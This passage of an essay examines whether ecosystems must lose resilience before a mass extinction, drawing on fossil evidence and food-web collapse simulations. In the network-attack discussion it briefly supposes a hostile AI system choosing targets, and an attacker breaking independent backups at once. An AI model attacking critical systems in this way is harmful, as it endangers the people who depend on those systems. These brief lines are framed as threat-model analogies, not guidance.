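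The problem is that almost any extinction can fit the pattern of a long stress (a press) combined with a sudden shock (a pulse). Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, report evidence of rapid environmental change at every major mass extinction. *Impacts, volcanism and mass extinction* (2005) describes a combination of volcanic activity, warming, rising seas and loss of oxygen at four of them. A flood eruption could even supply both the press and the pulse. According to Ivanov, the main phase of the Siberian Traps lasted about two million years, but the eruptions themselves lasted only around ten thousand years.

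To test the broader version, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large and how long a change must be to count as a press, and then look for presses in quiet intervals too. If climate or sea level was changing in most quiet intervals, finding such a change before a mass extinction would be very weak evidence for the broader version.

The end-Permian extinction is a hard case for Arens and West, but it doesn't refute the claim that resilience must erode before a catastrophe can become irreversible. If the extinction had no separate pulse, it shows that a press can do permanent damage by itself. A counterexample would need a pulse that devastated healthy ecosystems, and the best candidate is the impact at the end of the Cretaceous.

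### Asteroid and volcano at the end of the Cretaceous

When the asteroid hit Mexico 66 million years ago, another flood eruption, the Deccan Traps, was already under way in India. Press and pulse therefore coincided. The question is whether the impact would have been as destructive without the volcanism.

Green and colleagues think volcanism contributed more to the extinction than is usually assumed. Using their link between eruption rate and extinction, they predict that the Deccan Traps alone would have removed 40.3 per cent of genera, give or take 5.1 points, close to the actual loss of 41.9 per cent. However, the Deccan Traps seem to be among the eruptions they used to establish the link, which would make the agreement partly circular. Taken literally, the result would also mean that the largest impact of the period caused almost none of the extinction. But Green and colleagues allow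 that the impact made the extinction faster and more severe, and they point to high-latitude fossils that are compatible with gradual losses beforehand.

The timing of the end-Cretaceous mass extinction favours the asteroid impact over the Deccan Traps eruptions as the cause. Wilf, Carvalho and Stiles (2023), in *The end-Cretaceous plant extinction*, call the extinction geologically instantaneous. According to Green and colleagues' dates, the warming that accompanied the eruptions began about 300,000 years earlier and had been fading for about 150,000 years when the asteroid struck. If that warming was the main stress, conditions may have been improving by then, though lava was still flowing.

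Looking at which animals died is another way to separate the two causes. Payne and colleagues report that sea urchins suffered more extinction close to the impact site, which is hard to explain by volcanism in India. They also compare the end-Cretaceous extinction with the end-Permian and end-Triassic ones, which coincided with volcanism and hit animals sensitive to acidic water especially hard. At the end of the Cretaceous, such animals were more likely than others to survive. This may suggest a different cause, but the evidence is weak because one study found similar patterns in many ordinary intervals once it separated animals living on the sea floor from those that swim or drift.

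The Deccan Traps may still have had an effect. Arens and West suggested in a 2009 abstract that volcanism and other long-term changes had already endangered some groups of land vertebrates and favoured others, which would help to explain why the impact wiped out some and spared others. That may well be true of particular groups even if the impact could have caused a mass extinction on its own.

### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

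Dinosaurs are the best-known example of a group that may have weakened before the impact. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* (Condamine, Guinot and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 1,600 fossil finds from 247 species in six families. It estimated how often species appeared and died out, allowing for the chance that a species left no fossils. It found that from about 76 million years ago, ten million years before the impact, species were dying out faster than new ones replaced them. The decline coincided with a cooling climate, and extinction also rose as the variety of plant-eating dinosaurs fell.

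Condamine and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found no decline. Dinosaur fossils come from a limited number of rock formations, and a group can seem to shrink when there is less suitable rock to search. Chiarenza and colleagues used models of climate and environment to argue that this could explain the apparent decline in North America. Condamine and colleagues reply that, by their estimate, fossils from the last two stages of the Cretaceous are unusually plentiful for the number of species. They also found a decline in both the Old World and the New World, although it began about four million years later in the Old World. Their data come mostly from northern continents, so they provide little evidence about dinosaurs elsewhere.

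The number of species is also an imperfect measure of resilience. A family with a few widespread, adaptable species might cope with a disaster better than one with many local species. Condamine and colleagues' figures make it doubtful that the decline determined which families survived. Before the impact, the horned dinosaurs fell from about 15 species to two, while the duck-billed hadrosaurs fell only from about 20 to about 13. Both families died out. If a long decline had been essential to extinction, the hadrosaurs might have been expected to fare better.

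Six families are too few to prove much, and dinosaurs also depended on plants and prey that may have been in worse condition. Simulations of whole food webs are better suited to testing that possibility. The dispute over dinosaur numbers has limited bearing on the necessity claim, because even if the decline was real, someone would still have to show that dinosaurs at their peak would have survived.

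### Darkness without earlier stress

A computer model can approximate the effects of the asteroid impact without the Deccan Traps eruptions, which can't be done with the fossil record. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) simulated plankton across the whole ocean for the century after the impact. They started with 112 types of plankton, which differed in size and in how they get food, and ran the model in a Late Cretaceous climate until the community stabilized with 99 types. They then added three effects of the impact: years of reduced sunlight, a pulse of carbon dioxide, and dust that added nutrients to the sea.

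The average sea surface temperature fell from 26.4 to 12.3 degrees Celsius within three years. Plankton produced 99.5 per cent less new organic matter, and only 22 of the 99 plankton types survived. All the foraminifera (single-celled drifters, many with chalky shells) died out, along with 84 per cent of the other animal-like plankton and 65 per cent of the plant-like types. The survivors were tiny, and more of them lived at high latitudes, which broadly agrees with the fossils.

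Ying and colleagues then simulated each effect separately. Reduced sunlight alone caused most of the extinctions, and the carbon dioxide had almost no effect. To distinguish the effect of cold from that of darkness, they repeated the simulation but kept the sea at its old temperature, and nearly as many types died out. When they gave the plankton normal light but kept the cold, most types survived except in places such as the Southern Ocean. The main cause was therefore starvation, which began with the plankton that need light to grow and spread to everything that ate them.

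This is strong evidence against the necessity claim as a rule about ecosystems. Darkness destroyed most of the simulated plankton even though they had not been through volcanic stress or a long decline. The result is less informative about the likelihood claim, because Ying and colleagues did not subject a weakened community to the same darkness. Earlier erosion might have made the losses worse or hardly changed them.

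The simulation has other limits. It covers only plankton and groups them by type, so losing 78 per cent of types is not the same as losing 78 per cent of species. It leaves out the direct effects of acidic water on living things. The pattern of extinction matched the fossils only when the researchers made larger plankton easier to wipe out, by setting the survival threshold for each type at the mass of one individual. There are good biological reasons for that choice.

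When light returned to the simulated ocean, the surviving plankton bloomed and the ocean soon became productive again. Within years, the survivors filled much of the ecological role of the earlier, larger community. The 77 lost types never came back, because the model does not simulate the evolution of new types.

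## How food-web collapse is simulated

To test whether a weakened ecosystem loses more than a healthy one, researchers need to apply the same shock to communities in different condition. Palaeontologists do this with a method called cascading extinction on graphs (networks), which Roopnarine set out in *Extinction cascades and catastrophe in ancient food webs* (2006). The method estimates secondary extinctions, in which a species dies out because species it depended on or interacted with were lost or changed.

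### From fossils to food webs

Fossils rarely show which species ate which. A bite mark or a stomach's contents may record one meal, but the animal probably ate many other things. Researchers can more easily work out the general kind of food an animal ate, using its body, its habitat and its living relatives. Roopnarine therefore sorts species into guilds, groups with the same kinds of prey and predators, and links two guilds if some species in one could have eaten some in the other.

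In *Ecological dynamics of terrestrial and freshwater ecosystems across three mid-Phanerozoic mass extinctions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 14 communities from north-west China with 436 known animal species. They sorted reptiles and the relatives of early mammals by diet and by skull length, mostly in steps of 100 millimetres. They assumed that carnivores could eat animals up to two size classes larger or smaller than themselves. In all, they had 25 guilds and 170 links between them.

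A computer then turns the guild network into possible food webs of individual species. For each consumer, it randomly draws a number of food species, r, from a distribution that gives most consumers few foods and a few consumers many. In Roopnarine's version, the probability of drawing r is proportional to 1/r², so consumers with one food are four times as common as consumers with two. The computer then picks that many species at random from the guilds the consumer could eat. Any single web will be wrong in detail, so researchers generate many. Roopnarine ran 30 simulations for each setting, and Huang and colleagues drew 100 webs for each community.

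### The first extinctions

The simulated disaster cuts primary production, the growth of plants, algae and other organisms that make their own food. Roopnarine represents this by removing producer species at random. Suppose that ω of the M producer species are gone. In the simplest version of the model, a consumer that eats r of them dies only if all r are among the missing. The probability of its extinction, e, is

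p(e | ω) = ω! (M − r)! / [M! (ω − r)!],

or zero if ω is smaller than r. With ten producers and five of them gone, a consumer with one food has a 50 per cent chance of dying out. With two foods the chance is 22 per cent, and with five it is 0.4 per cent.

Adding this up over a guild of N₁ consumers gives the expected number of secondary extinctions, ψ₁:

ψ₁ = N₁ × Σ p(r) × ω! (M − r)! / [M! (ω − r)!],

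where p(r) is the share of consumers with r foods and the sum runs from the smallest r up to ω. The same formula then gives the losses among the predators that eat those consumers, with N₁ in place of M and ψ₁ in place of ω.

Real populations usually die out before their last food is gone, because bad luck can finish off a small population. Roopnarine therefore gives each species an extinction threshold, T, between 0 and 1. A consumer that has lost n of its r foods dies when

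T ≥ 1 − n/r.

A consumer goes extinct when the fraction of its foods that remains falls to T. If T is 0.1, a consumer with ten foods goes extinct after losing nine. On average, consumers lose the same fraction of their foods as the community loses of its producers (ω/M), so extinction becomes likely when T ≥ 1 − ω/M.

Neither of these versions produces a sudden collapse. Roopnarine tested both on a small web with 1,000 producers, 100 plant-eaters and 10 predators. In the simplest version, secondary extinctions rose roughly in proportion to the producers lost. With the threshold, secondary extinctions began earlier and rose quickly at first. The rise then slowed because the surviving consumers had more alternative foods.

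### How compensation makes the collapse abrupt

An animal that loses one food will usually eat more of the others. Roopnarine's full model includes this compensation. Each consumer spreads its feeding evenly, so it puts a pressure of 1/r on each of its foods. The total predation intensity on a species with d predators is

S = Σ 1/rᵢ, for i from 1 to d.

(S now stands for predation rather than the size of a shock.) A predator that eats a fixed amount takes a quarter of its food from each of four prey species. When one species dies out, the predator takes a third from each of the other three. After the second extinction it takes half from each, and after the third it takes everything from the last species. Each loss does more harm than the one before, raising the pressure on each survivor by 33 per cent, then 50, then 100.

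Competition works in the other direction. Each species has a competitive rank, R, within its guild, and the rank improves if stronger competitors die out. In the full model a species goes extinct when

T ≥ 1 − ½ [(S_ω − S₀)/S₀ + (R₀ − R_ω)/R₀],

where the subscript 0 marks values before the shock and ω marks values after it. If its rank stays the same and T is 0.1, a species dies once predation reaches 2.8 times its original level.

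After each round of extinctions, the computer recalculates the strength of every link and checks which species have now crossed their thresholds. Predators that have lost prey eat more of the remaining prey species, so more of those die out, and the surviving predators then eat even more of what is left.

The result is abrupt because extinctions spread like a chain reaction. The cascade dies away if each extinction causes fewer than one further extinction on average, but if each causes more than one, it grows until it starts to run out of species. Removing producers raises that average gradually, but the outcome changes suddenly when the average passes one.

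Roopnarine found this jump in three imaginary marine webs, each with 2,600 producers and modelled on the guilds of a different era. Secondary extinction was fairly low with 90 per cent of producers gone, but by 93 per cent, after the loss of only 78 more, the webs had collapsed. Including competition did not prevent the jump, although in some guilds it left the weaker competitors as the main survivors. Raising the extinction thresholds of carnivores from 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.5 made almost no difference.

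Something similar could happen to hospitals. If one of ten equally busy hospitals closes and its patients are spread evenly, each of the others gets about 11 per cent more patients. If five have already closed, the next closure gives each remaining hospital 25 per cent more. Sending patients elsewhere is sensible every time, but it can overload the hospitals that remain. A government, unlike an ecosystem, can anticipate this and put up tents or call in the army.

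Compensation in nature isn't always harmful. Consumers in Roopnarine's model can only eat more of their existing foods, whereas real animals may find new ones. *Network rewiring conserves the topology of drought-impaired food webs* (Ma, Kratina and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of experimental stream communities after two years with or without drought. The drought webs had 13 fewer consumer species on average, but nearly all the surviving consumers had changed their diets. As a result, the pattern of links was still 80 per cent similar to that in the webs without drought, ignoring which species filled which position. However, less food energy generally flowed through the drought webs, a decline that the pattern of links didn't show.

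Switching to new foods can also spread the damage. In the simulations in *Robustness of rigid and adaptive networks to species loss*, the first species removals caused more secondary extinctions when consumers could switch foods than when they could not, because a consumer that switches may overexploit its new food. Whether compensating for lost food protects a community seems to depend on how much spare food there is, which the fossil record doesn't preserve.

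### Reading the collapse threshold off the curve

Researchers plot the share of consumers that died out against the cut in production. The curve usually stays low over a wide range and then jumps. The collapse threshold is the cut at which the largest jump occurs. Huang and colleagues locate it with changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where the pattern in a series of numbers changes. Each of a community's 100 webs has its own threshold, so every community has an average threshold and a spread around it. One community had an average of 0.633, meaning that a typical web collapsed once production had fallen by about 63 per cent.

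A higher threshold means that the community can withstand a larger shock, much like the margin 1 − a in the one-equation society. But the modeller chose a directly, while the collapse threshold results from the links between species. Every one of these webs has some fatal shock by construction, because consumers cannot live without food, so finding one is not evidence against the necessity claim.

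The flat part of the curve makes monitoring difficult. *Effects of macroalgae loss in an Antarctic marine food web* simulated the loss of seaweeds from a living community and concluded that changes in the community's structure might go unnoticed until most of the seaweed species were affected.

### Models that only delete links

A simpler kind of model leaves out compensation. It removes species one at a time, along with their links, and counts a consumer as extinct when it has nothing left to eat. *Network structure and biodiversity loss in food webs* (Dunne, Williams and Martinez, 2002) applied this method to 16 food webs from living ecosystems.

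Removing species at random increased secondary extinctions gradually. Removing the most connected species first revealed a threshold in many webs, beyond which each removal did about four to eight times as much damage as before. The threshold came after the loss of 20 to 30 per cent of species in webs with about 7 to 14 per cent of all possible feeding links, and after 40 to 50 per cent in denser webs. So a collapse can be abrupt without any compensation if the most connected species are lost first. In Roopnarine's model, even random losses are enough to cause an abrupt collapse.

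Network researchers call random losses "errors" and the removal of the most connected parts "attacks". An asteroid strike is closer to an error, while a hostile AI system might be able to choose its targets. In the four food webs with the smallest share of possible feeding links, removing the most connected fifth of species caused most of the others to die out. Removing a fifth of species at random caused about 20 per cent to die out in one of those webs and less than 10 per cent in the other three.

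The most obvious targets are not necessarily the best ones for an attacker. Dunne and colleagues also removed the *least* connected species first, which usually did little harm. But in a web of British grasses and the insects that live in them, losing two grasses with a single plant-eater each led to nine further extinctions, because specialist wasps depended on the grasses and other insects depended on the wasps.

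Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that deleting links may overestimate the damage, because consumers can switch foods. It may also underestimate the damage, because species depend on each other for more than food. The loss of corals or beavers, for example, would harm animals that never eat them.

### What redundancy can and cannot do

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how redundancy protects a community. Suppose a community needs 20 functions, such as pollination or the decay of dead wood, and n interchangeable species can perform each one. A disaster kills each species with probability q, independently of the others. A function is lost only if all n of its species die, which has probability qⁿ. The chance that all 20 functions survive is (1 − qⁿ)²⁰.

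| Chance that each species dies (q) | One function lost, n = 5 | One function lost, n = 2 | All 20 functions survive, n = 5 | All 20 functions survive, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% | 99.98% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 25% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 98% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Before the disaster, every function works in both communities, so both seem healthy. When each species has an even chance of dying, the community with five species per function keeps all its functions about half the time, while the one with two almost never does. Losing species can therefore make a community much more vulnerable before anyone notices a loss of function.

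The bottom row is closer to the case that the necessity claim rules out, in which a community collapses without earlier erosion. When a disaster kills 99 per cent of species, even the community with full redundancy almost certainly fails, so earlier erosion hardly changes the result. The community would need about 300 species per function to bring the chance of losing a given function below 5 per cent.

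Redundancy also helps in more detailed models. *Biodiversity lessens the risk of cascading extinction in model food webs* (2000) found that losing one species was less likely to cause further losses when each functional group had more species. *An ecological network approach to predict ecosystem service vulnerability to species losses* found that the benefits people get from ecosystems were generally less vulnerable to species losses when more species provided them.

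However, the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that species die independently. In a common-cause failure, supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a weakness. If one event kills either all the species that perform a function or none of them, with equal probability, the function is lost half the time, whether there are two species or five hundred.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that kills every species in the group, and that otherwise each species dies independently with probability 0.5. The chance of losing the function is 12.8 per cent with five species and 10.1 per cent with ten. Adding species cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

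Two of the webs that Dunne and colleagues studied had a shared weakness of this kind. Every food chain in Skipwith Pond, in England, began with dead organic matter. The researchers removed nine highly connected species without causing any secondary extinctions, but the whole web collapsed when they removed the dead matter in the tenth step. The other web collapsed as soon as it lost one shrub, Scotch broom. That result is partly an artefact, because the ecologists who compiled the web had started from the shrub and recorded only what depended on it.

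Institutions can share weaknesses too. A region with five ambulance dispatch centres has little protection against a faulty software update if all five run the same program. The same would apply to offices that used to make decisions separately and now rely on one AI model. That change would count as prior erosion of resilience, even if every office works better than before.

A capable attacker might also be able to make backups that share no parts fail together, by finding a separate way into each and attacking them all at once. This is harder than exploiting one shared flaw, but it would not require any earlier loss of redundancy.

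### Comparisons and forecasts

Cascading extinction on graphs is much better suited to comparing communities than to predicting how many species a disaster would kill. *Modeling The Role Of Primary Productivity Disruption In End-Permian Extinctions, Karoo Basin* (Angielczyk, Roopnarine and Wang, 2005) uses it to estimate that 69 to 87 per cent of producers, depending on the settings, would have had to shut down to cause the animal extinctions seen in South African fossils. Roopnarine warns against simply adjusting the settings until the model matches the fossils, because quite different settings can probably produce the same result.

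Even the size of the initial food supply is an assumption. Fossils provide little evidence of how much plants grew, so researchers infer the supply from the animals that lived on it. Huang and colleagues set production at ten times the number of plant-eating species. A 60 per cent cut is therefore relative to what the community is assumed to have needed, and the model would not show whether the community was already short of food.

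If every community is modelled the same way, many of these errors should affect them all similarly and partly cancel out in a comparison. Angielczyk, Roopnarine and colleagues tested this on eight South African communities in *Sensitivity Analysis of Food Web Models for Permian and Triassic Terrestrial Communities* (2006). They let small four-legged animals eat both plants and meat, and gave predators on land and in water more similar diets. They also set the number of species in each guild to the lowest, average or highest value found among the eight. Controlling the number of species made the communities more alike, but many of the original differences remained. Some of the apparent difference in resilience between two communities may therefore depend on how many species collectors happened to find.

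In *Are We Mapping Ecosystems or Models?*, Strydom, Karapunar and colleagues rebuilt the same four fossil communities from Yorkshire using six methods. The methods often gave different results for who ate whom and how extinctions spread, but they ranked the disaster scenarios in broadly the same order. This supports using such simulations to make comparisons, though ranking disasters is not quite the same as ranking communities. Roopnarine's method was not among the six, but one of them follows a similar approach.

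Soft-bodied animals are a harder problem because many leave no fossils. According to *The importance of soft-bodied organisms in ancient food webs*, their absence from the fossil record makes ancient webs look less stable than they were, with too little predation and too many consumers with broad diets. The bias was consistent enough across the webs studied that researchers may be able to correct for it. It would matter most when comparing a site that preserved worms with one that did not, since the difference in preservation could be mistaken for a difference in resilience.

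Huang and colleagues had to estimate the number of insect species in communities where few insects had fossilized. They used the formula 45.267x + 46.997, where x is the number of insect-eating species divided by the number of guilds those species fed on. For x = 2, this gives about 138 insect species. The method is reasonable, but it assumes that predators and prey were in their usual proportions, which may not be true of an ecosystem under stress.

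The models also do not match some fossil evidence. Payne and colleagues note that models in which extinction spreads upwards from the producers predict heavier losses among smaller animals. But in the end-Cretaceous extinction, which has the best evidence for a collapse of production, larger species suffered more in some groups.

The simulation ends with the extinctions, so it does not show whether a collapsed community could recover. Roopnarine suggests that recovery might show hysteresis, like that of the overgrazed pasture. The surviving species would also have to evolve into new ones and form new communities, and he leaves both processes to other models.

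## What food-web simulations found about weakened ecosystems

If prolonged stress makes ecosystems more fragile, communities that lived just before a disaster should collapse more easily in simulations than older communities from the same region. *Late Cretaceous restructuring of terrestrial communities facilitated the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (Mitchell, Roopnarine and Angielczyk, 2012) tested this for the asteroid impact 66 million years ago by simulating 17 communities of North American land animals and cutting plant growth by larger and larger amounts. Seven lived in the last two million years before the impact, and the other ten lived in the 13 million years before that.

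The later communities lost more species for the same loss of plants and collapsed after a smaller cut in plant growth. In the University of Chicago's *Ancient ecosystem's vulnerability to catastrophe contributed to dinosaur extinction*, Mitchell attributed the difference to changes in a few important groups, including small mammals and plant-eating dinosaurs such as *Triceratops*. The researchers suspect that a changing climate was partly responsible, along with the drying up of a shallow sea that had covered part of the continent.

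Angielczyk said that knowing exactly what each animal ate matters much less than knowing the general kinds of diet and how many species shared each one. Those counts may depend partly on how many species collectors happened to find at each site.

Mitchell and colleagues cautioned that an impact at any time in the previous 13 million years would almost certainly have caused a mass extinction too, though probably a milder one in North America. They also found no sign that the later communities were close to collapse before the asteroid arrived, and Mitchell thought they could have carried on successfully without it.

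The study therefore supports the claim that an earlier loss of resilience makes an irreversible catastrophe more likely, but counts against the claim that such a loss is necessary. The later communities fared worse, but the sturdier ones would also have suffered a mass extinction. The later communities' weakness also did no lasting damage until a very large shock hit.

García-Girón, Chiarenza and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in food webs and niche stability shaped survivorship and extinction*, studied the same region with a method that does not assume who ate whom. They measured how the mix of species in each guild changed from one fossil site to another, and linked two guilds if their changes still matched after allowing for all the other guilds. Between about 84 and 72 million years ago, 41 per cent of the possible links were present, compared with 32 per cent in the last six million years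 before the impact. The largest plant-eating dinosaurs had become less influential, and medium-sized dinosaurs made up for only part of the loss. García-Girón and colleagues think this fits the idea that the last communities were less stable.

The density of feeding links may be a poor guide to stability, though. It rose to 42 per cent after the impact, when the region had just lost all its dinosaurs except birds. Huang and colleagues simulated communities from north-west China and found unusually dense links in several of the least stable ones, partly because small communities tend to have dense webs. The two studies define links differently, but neither gives much reason to think that a web with sparser links is weaker.

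Researchers also disagree about what the food webs imply for the dinosaurs. Condamine and colleagues see the simulations as consistent with a long decline. García-Girón and colleagues found that dinosaurs kept to much the same range of habitats until their extinction, which they take as evidence against a long decline. Small animals, including mammals, had meanwhile become more influential and spread into more habitats. These changes may have helped some of them survive, even though they weakened the community as a whole.

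### Three extinctions in north-west China

The 14 communities from north-west China span three mass extinctions. The North American pattern repeats in the two smaller extinctions but not in the largest.

| Extinction | Stability of the local community beforehand | Genera of four-legged land animals lost | Return of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guadalupian–Lopingian, in the Permian | Low, after a stepwise decline | 64–80% | Rapid |
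| End-Permian | Had rebounded | About 89% | Only in the Middle Triassic |
| End-Triassic | Low, after a sharp drop | About 41% | Rapid |

Huang and colleagues suggest that weak communities may have contributed to the two smaller extinctions, as in North America. But the worst of the three, the end-Permian extinction, struck a community that had recovered from its earlier weakness. If a community's condition beforehand were the main influence on the damage, the end-Permian extinction should have been the mildest.

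The obvious explanation is that the end-Permian shock was bigger. The number of plant species known from the region fell from 60 to seven. Species counts don't measure plant growth, but if growth fell by a roughly similar proportion, the cut was far larger than the 63 per cent that a typical pre-extinction web could withstand. The likelihood claim is about communities facing the same shock. These three faced different shocks, so comparing them doesn't refute it.

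Another problem with the end-Triassic case is that geologists have not determined exactly where the extinction falls in the local rocks. Huang and colleagues think that a local disruption came before the main extinction, but when the dates are this imprecise, it is hard to tell an earlier weakness from the first stage of the extinction itself.

The simulations also give some idea of how much a loss of resilience matters. Across the end-Permian extinction, the average collapse threshold fell from 0.633 to 0.569, so only a cut in production between about 57 and 63 per cent would have ruined a typical later web but spared a typical earlier one. In the plankton model of the asteroid impact, production fell much further than that. (The plankton lived in the sea and these communities on land and in fresh water, so the comparison is loose.)

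The averages also don't show that the thresholds became less predictable after the extinction, varying much more from one simulated web to another. The next community in the sequence lost many species even when production fell by only 10 to 40 per cent. A community like that could be in danger from disturbances that would barely have affected its predecessors.

Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the loss of species or the loss of whole guilds caused the weakness, because the two happened together. They attribute much of the recovery to the appearance of tadpole shrimps, small freshwater crustaceans that had feeding links with 12 other guilds. Angielczyk drew a similar lesson from the North American study, where having many species did not guarantee protection and the kinds of species mattered too.

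### Losing species without losing functions

An ecosystem can lose many species before it stops working. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The stability and collapse of marine ecosystems during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction*, simulated marine communities from South China before, during and after the end-Permian extinction. More than half of the diversity disappeared in the first phase, yet the communities became only slightly less stable. Their stability collapsed in a second phase, about 61,000 years later.

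Redundancy could explain the delay. In a community of 100 species, divided into 20 guilds of five, a first disaster might kill three species in every guild. Each guild would still have two species, so every function would continue. If a second disaster then killed 30 of the remaining 40 species at random, about 11 of the 20 guilds would disappear on average. If the random loss of 30 species had come first, all 20 guilds would almost certainly have survived it. Between the two disasters, only a count of the species in each guild would have revealed the danger.

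It is less certain that the simulations measured this kind of hidden weakness. If the first phase had used up the community's reserves, we might expect stability to have fallen a lot, but it fell only a little. This may be because the model tests stability by cutting the food supply, while spare species help more against something that kills animals directly, such as heat or a lack of oxygen. A community could then do well in the test and still be in much greater danger from further warming.

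The first phase may not count as prior erosion either. If the Siberian eruptions drove both phases, the first was the start of the disaster, not a weakness that existed before it. It would resemble the first step of the attack that cuts communications before doing something worse. The South China study is therefore better evidence about how a collapse unfolds than about whether a healthy ecosystem would have survived.

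The 61,000-year interval is also uncertain. Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues (2026) put the gap between the two pulses at 60,000 years, give or take 48,000, in their review *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*. They add that some researchers see only one pulse, or one drawn-out extinction lasting less than 200,000 years.

### Can fossils support these food webs?

Richard Twitchett, a palaeontologist at the Natural History Museum who was not involved in the South China study, doubts that researchers can reconstruct marine food webs this way. Caton reports his objections in *Can ancient food webs help predict biodiversity collapse?* Most marine animals have soft bodies and rarely leave fossils, so much of any ancient web is missing. The fossils also came from nine sites spread over thousands of square kilometres, and Twitchett thinks many of the animals lived too far apart in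 space and time to have met.

The missing animals would matter less when comparing ecosystems before and after the extinction if about the same share were missing from each. But an extinction can change conditions on the sea floor and so change which animals fossilize. Nobody can fully check whether that happened using only the fossils that remain.

Later work by Huang, Xin and colleagues (2025) partly answers the objection about distance, though they do not present it as a reply to Twitchett. *Modeling Method Enhances Temporal Resolution of Deep-Time Food Web Stability Evolution* uses 4,653 fossil records of 503 species from a single site, Meishan in eastern China. The first and last known fossils of a species rarely mark its true beginning and end, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate when each species appeared and disappeared. They then divided 250,000 years into 50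 successive communities, each covering 5,000 years, and simulated 100 food webs for each community.

The collapse at Meishan came late too, and abruptly, roughly 90,000 years after the extinction began. Every thousand years, about three species disappeared in the first phase, one in the second and 2.7 in the third. The first and third phases were about equally fast, but only the third destroyed the structure of the community. The researchers think that the species lost earlier were mostly redundant, and that the third phase removed whole guilds.

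Finer time steps also showed that small simulated disturbances caused gradually more secondary extinctions over the 50,000 years before the collapse. This increase gave some warning, at least for a researcher who could simulate each community. The 2023 study could not show it because it had treated the extinction as a single stage of about 60,000 years.

The Meishan study is not fully independent of the earlier one because it reused the same map of which guilds ate which in South China, so any mistake in that map would affect both. It also cannot restore the missing soft-bodied animals. Even 5,000 years is a long time to treat as one community, since animals that lived 4,000 years apart never met.

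Twitchett accepts that all the species performing a particular function can disappear locally, as seems to have happened in South China, but he sees little evidence that this happened worldwide. He also considers dissolved oxygen the key tipping point for marine ecosystems. This suggests another explanation for the second phase, that conditions became so bad the ecosystem would have collapsed even if it had not lost species earlier.

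Newer work supports him on scale. *No global collapse of food webs across the Permian–Triassic Mass Extinction* (Karapunar, Strydom and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed marine food webs in seven regions, from the equator to high latitudes. More than 80 per cent of marine species died out, but the food webs did not collapse uniformly. Stougiannou (2026), summarizing the preprint, reports that food chains in most regions kept four levels throughout. At middle and high latitudes the webs became top-heavy, partly because predators evolved there or moved in from elsewhere.

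Tropical food webs were more vulnerable to secondary extinctions. Meishan, in South China, was one of the tropical sites, so the region may have been among the worst affected. In a University of Bristol news release about the 2023 study, Huang said total collapse is inevitable today unless people reverse biodiversity loss, although nobody can predict the tipping point. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because many regions lost most of their species but kept the basic structure of their food webs.

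### A diverse community that suffered anyway

The necessity claim needs a different test, in which a severe shock hits a community that still has plenty of redundancy. *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event* (Dunhill, Zarzyczny and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the Yorkshire coast. About 183 million years ago, early in the Toarcian age, volcanic eruptions warmed the oceans and large areas of sea floor lost their oxygen. The extinction was modest worldwide, with about 26 per cent of marine genera lost, but severe in Yorkshire.

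The researchers used 38,670 fossils to reconstruct the local food web before, just after and long after the extinction. The original community was diverse, and several guilds shared each broad way of life. About 60 per cent of the local marine species then disappeared, including 87 per cent of those on the sea floor. The survivors were mostly generalists, and only one guild was left to perform each key function.

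Dunhill and colleagues simulated 13 extinction scenarios to find out how the damage spread, and compared each result with the guilds that actually survived. The scenario that matched best killed burrowing animals first, as a lack of oxygen in the mud would. Predators on the sea floor, such as crustaceans, then lost their food. The initial shock therefore didn't have to kill every species directly, even in a community where many species filled the same roles.

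This regional case is an imperfect counterexample to the necessity claim. The "before" web combines fossils from a long period, so it could hide a weakening shortly before the extinction. Evidence from one shallow sea also does not show that a whole planet's ecosystems could fail in the same way.

The Yorkshire webs also complicate the likelihood claim. Dunhill and colleagues tested the webs' robustness by removing guilds at random, 500 times for each level of loss, and measuring how much of the web remained. The extinction had removed most of the redundancy, but the surviving web was about as robust as the original. Generalists can eat many different foods, and this may have made up for the missing guilds.

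The test is biased toward a reassuring result because it counts a consumer as extinct only when it has lost all its food, and because the web includes every feeding link that seems possible. Roopnarine's model, in which predators put more pressure on their remaining prey, might have given a less reassuring result.

Robustness did fall later, during the early recovery, when a variety of predators depended on relatively few animals lower in the food chain. That community was the weakest of the four in the study, yet it recovered. Communities in north-west China also stayed unstable throughout the Early Triassic and then regained their stability, so a fragile ecosystem can last a long time if no large enough disturbance hits it.

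The food-web simulations support a modest version of the claim that weakened ecosystems are more likely to suffer severe damage. The North American comparison is the best evidence for it, because the researchers applied the same simulated shocks to earlier and later communities. The end-Permian and Toarcian extinctions make it hard to argue that severe damage *requires* a weakened ecosystem. Gradual weakening followed by a shock remains one plausible route to such damage, and probably an important one when the shock is moderate.

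### What came back and what did not

The Yorkshire ecosystem took about seven million years to recover. By then, animals had reoccupied most of the original guilds, and several guilds again performed each broad function. Many of the original species were extinct, but others now filled similar roles.

The density of feeding links and the average number of prey per consumer returned to their old levels long before the number of guilds did. Someone who measured only the first two might have concluded that the ecosystem had fully recovered millions of years too early. The final community had longer food chains, more large predators and greater robustness than the one before the disaster.

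Some of the missing guilds returned to Yorkshire when oxygen came back to the sea floor. They had disappeared locally but survived elsewhere, so recovery did not depend entirely on evolution.

The oceans took at least as long to recover from the end-Permian extinction. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the number of species or genera took at least five million years to return to its old level, and many researchers date the full return of complex ecosystems to eight to ten million years after the extinction. The balance between swimming and bottom-dwelling animals may have taken even longer to recover. The new ecosystems included marine reptiles, which had no counterpart in the Permian, so Nicholls and colleagues ask whether "restructuring" would be a better word than "recovery".

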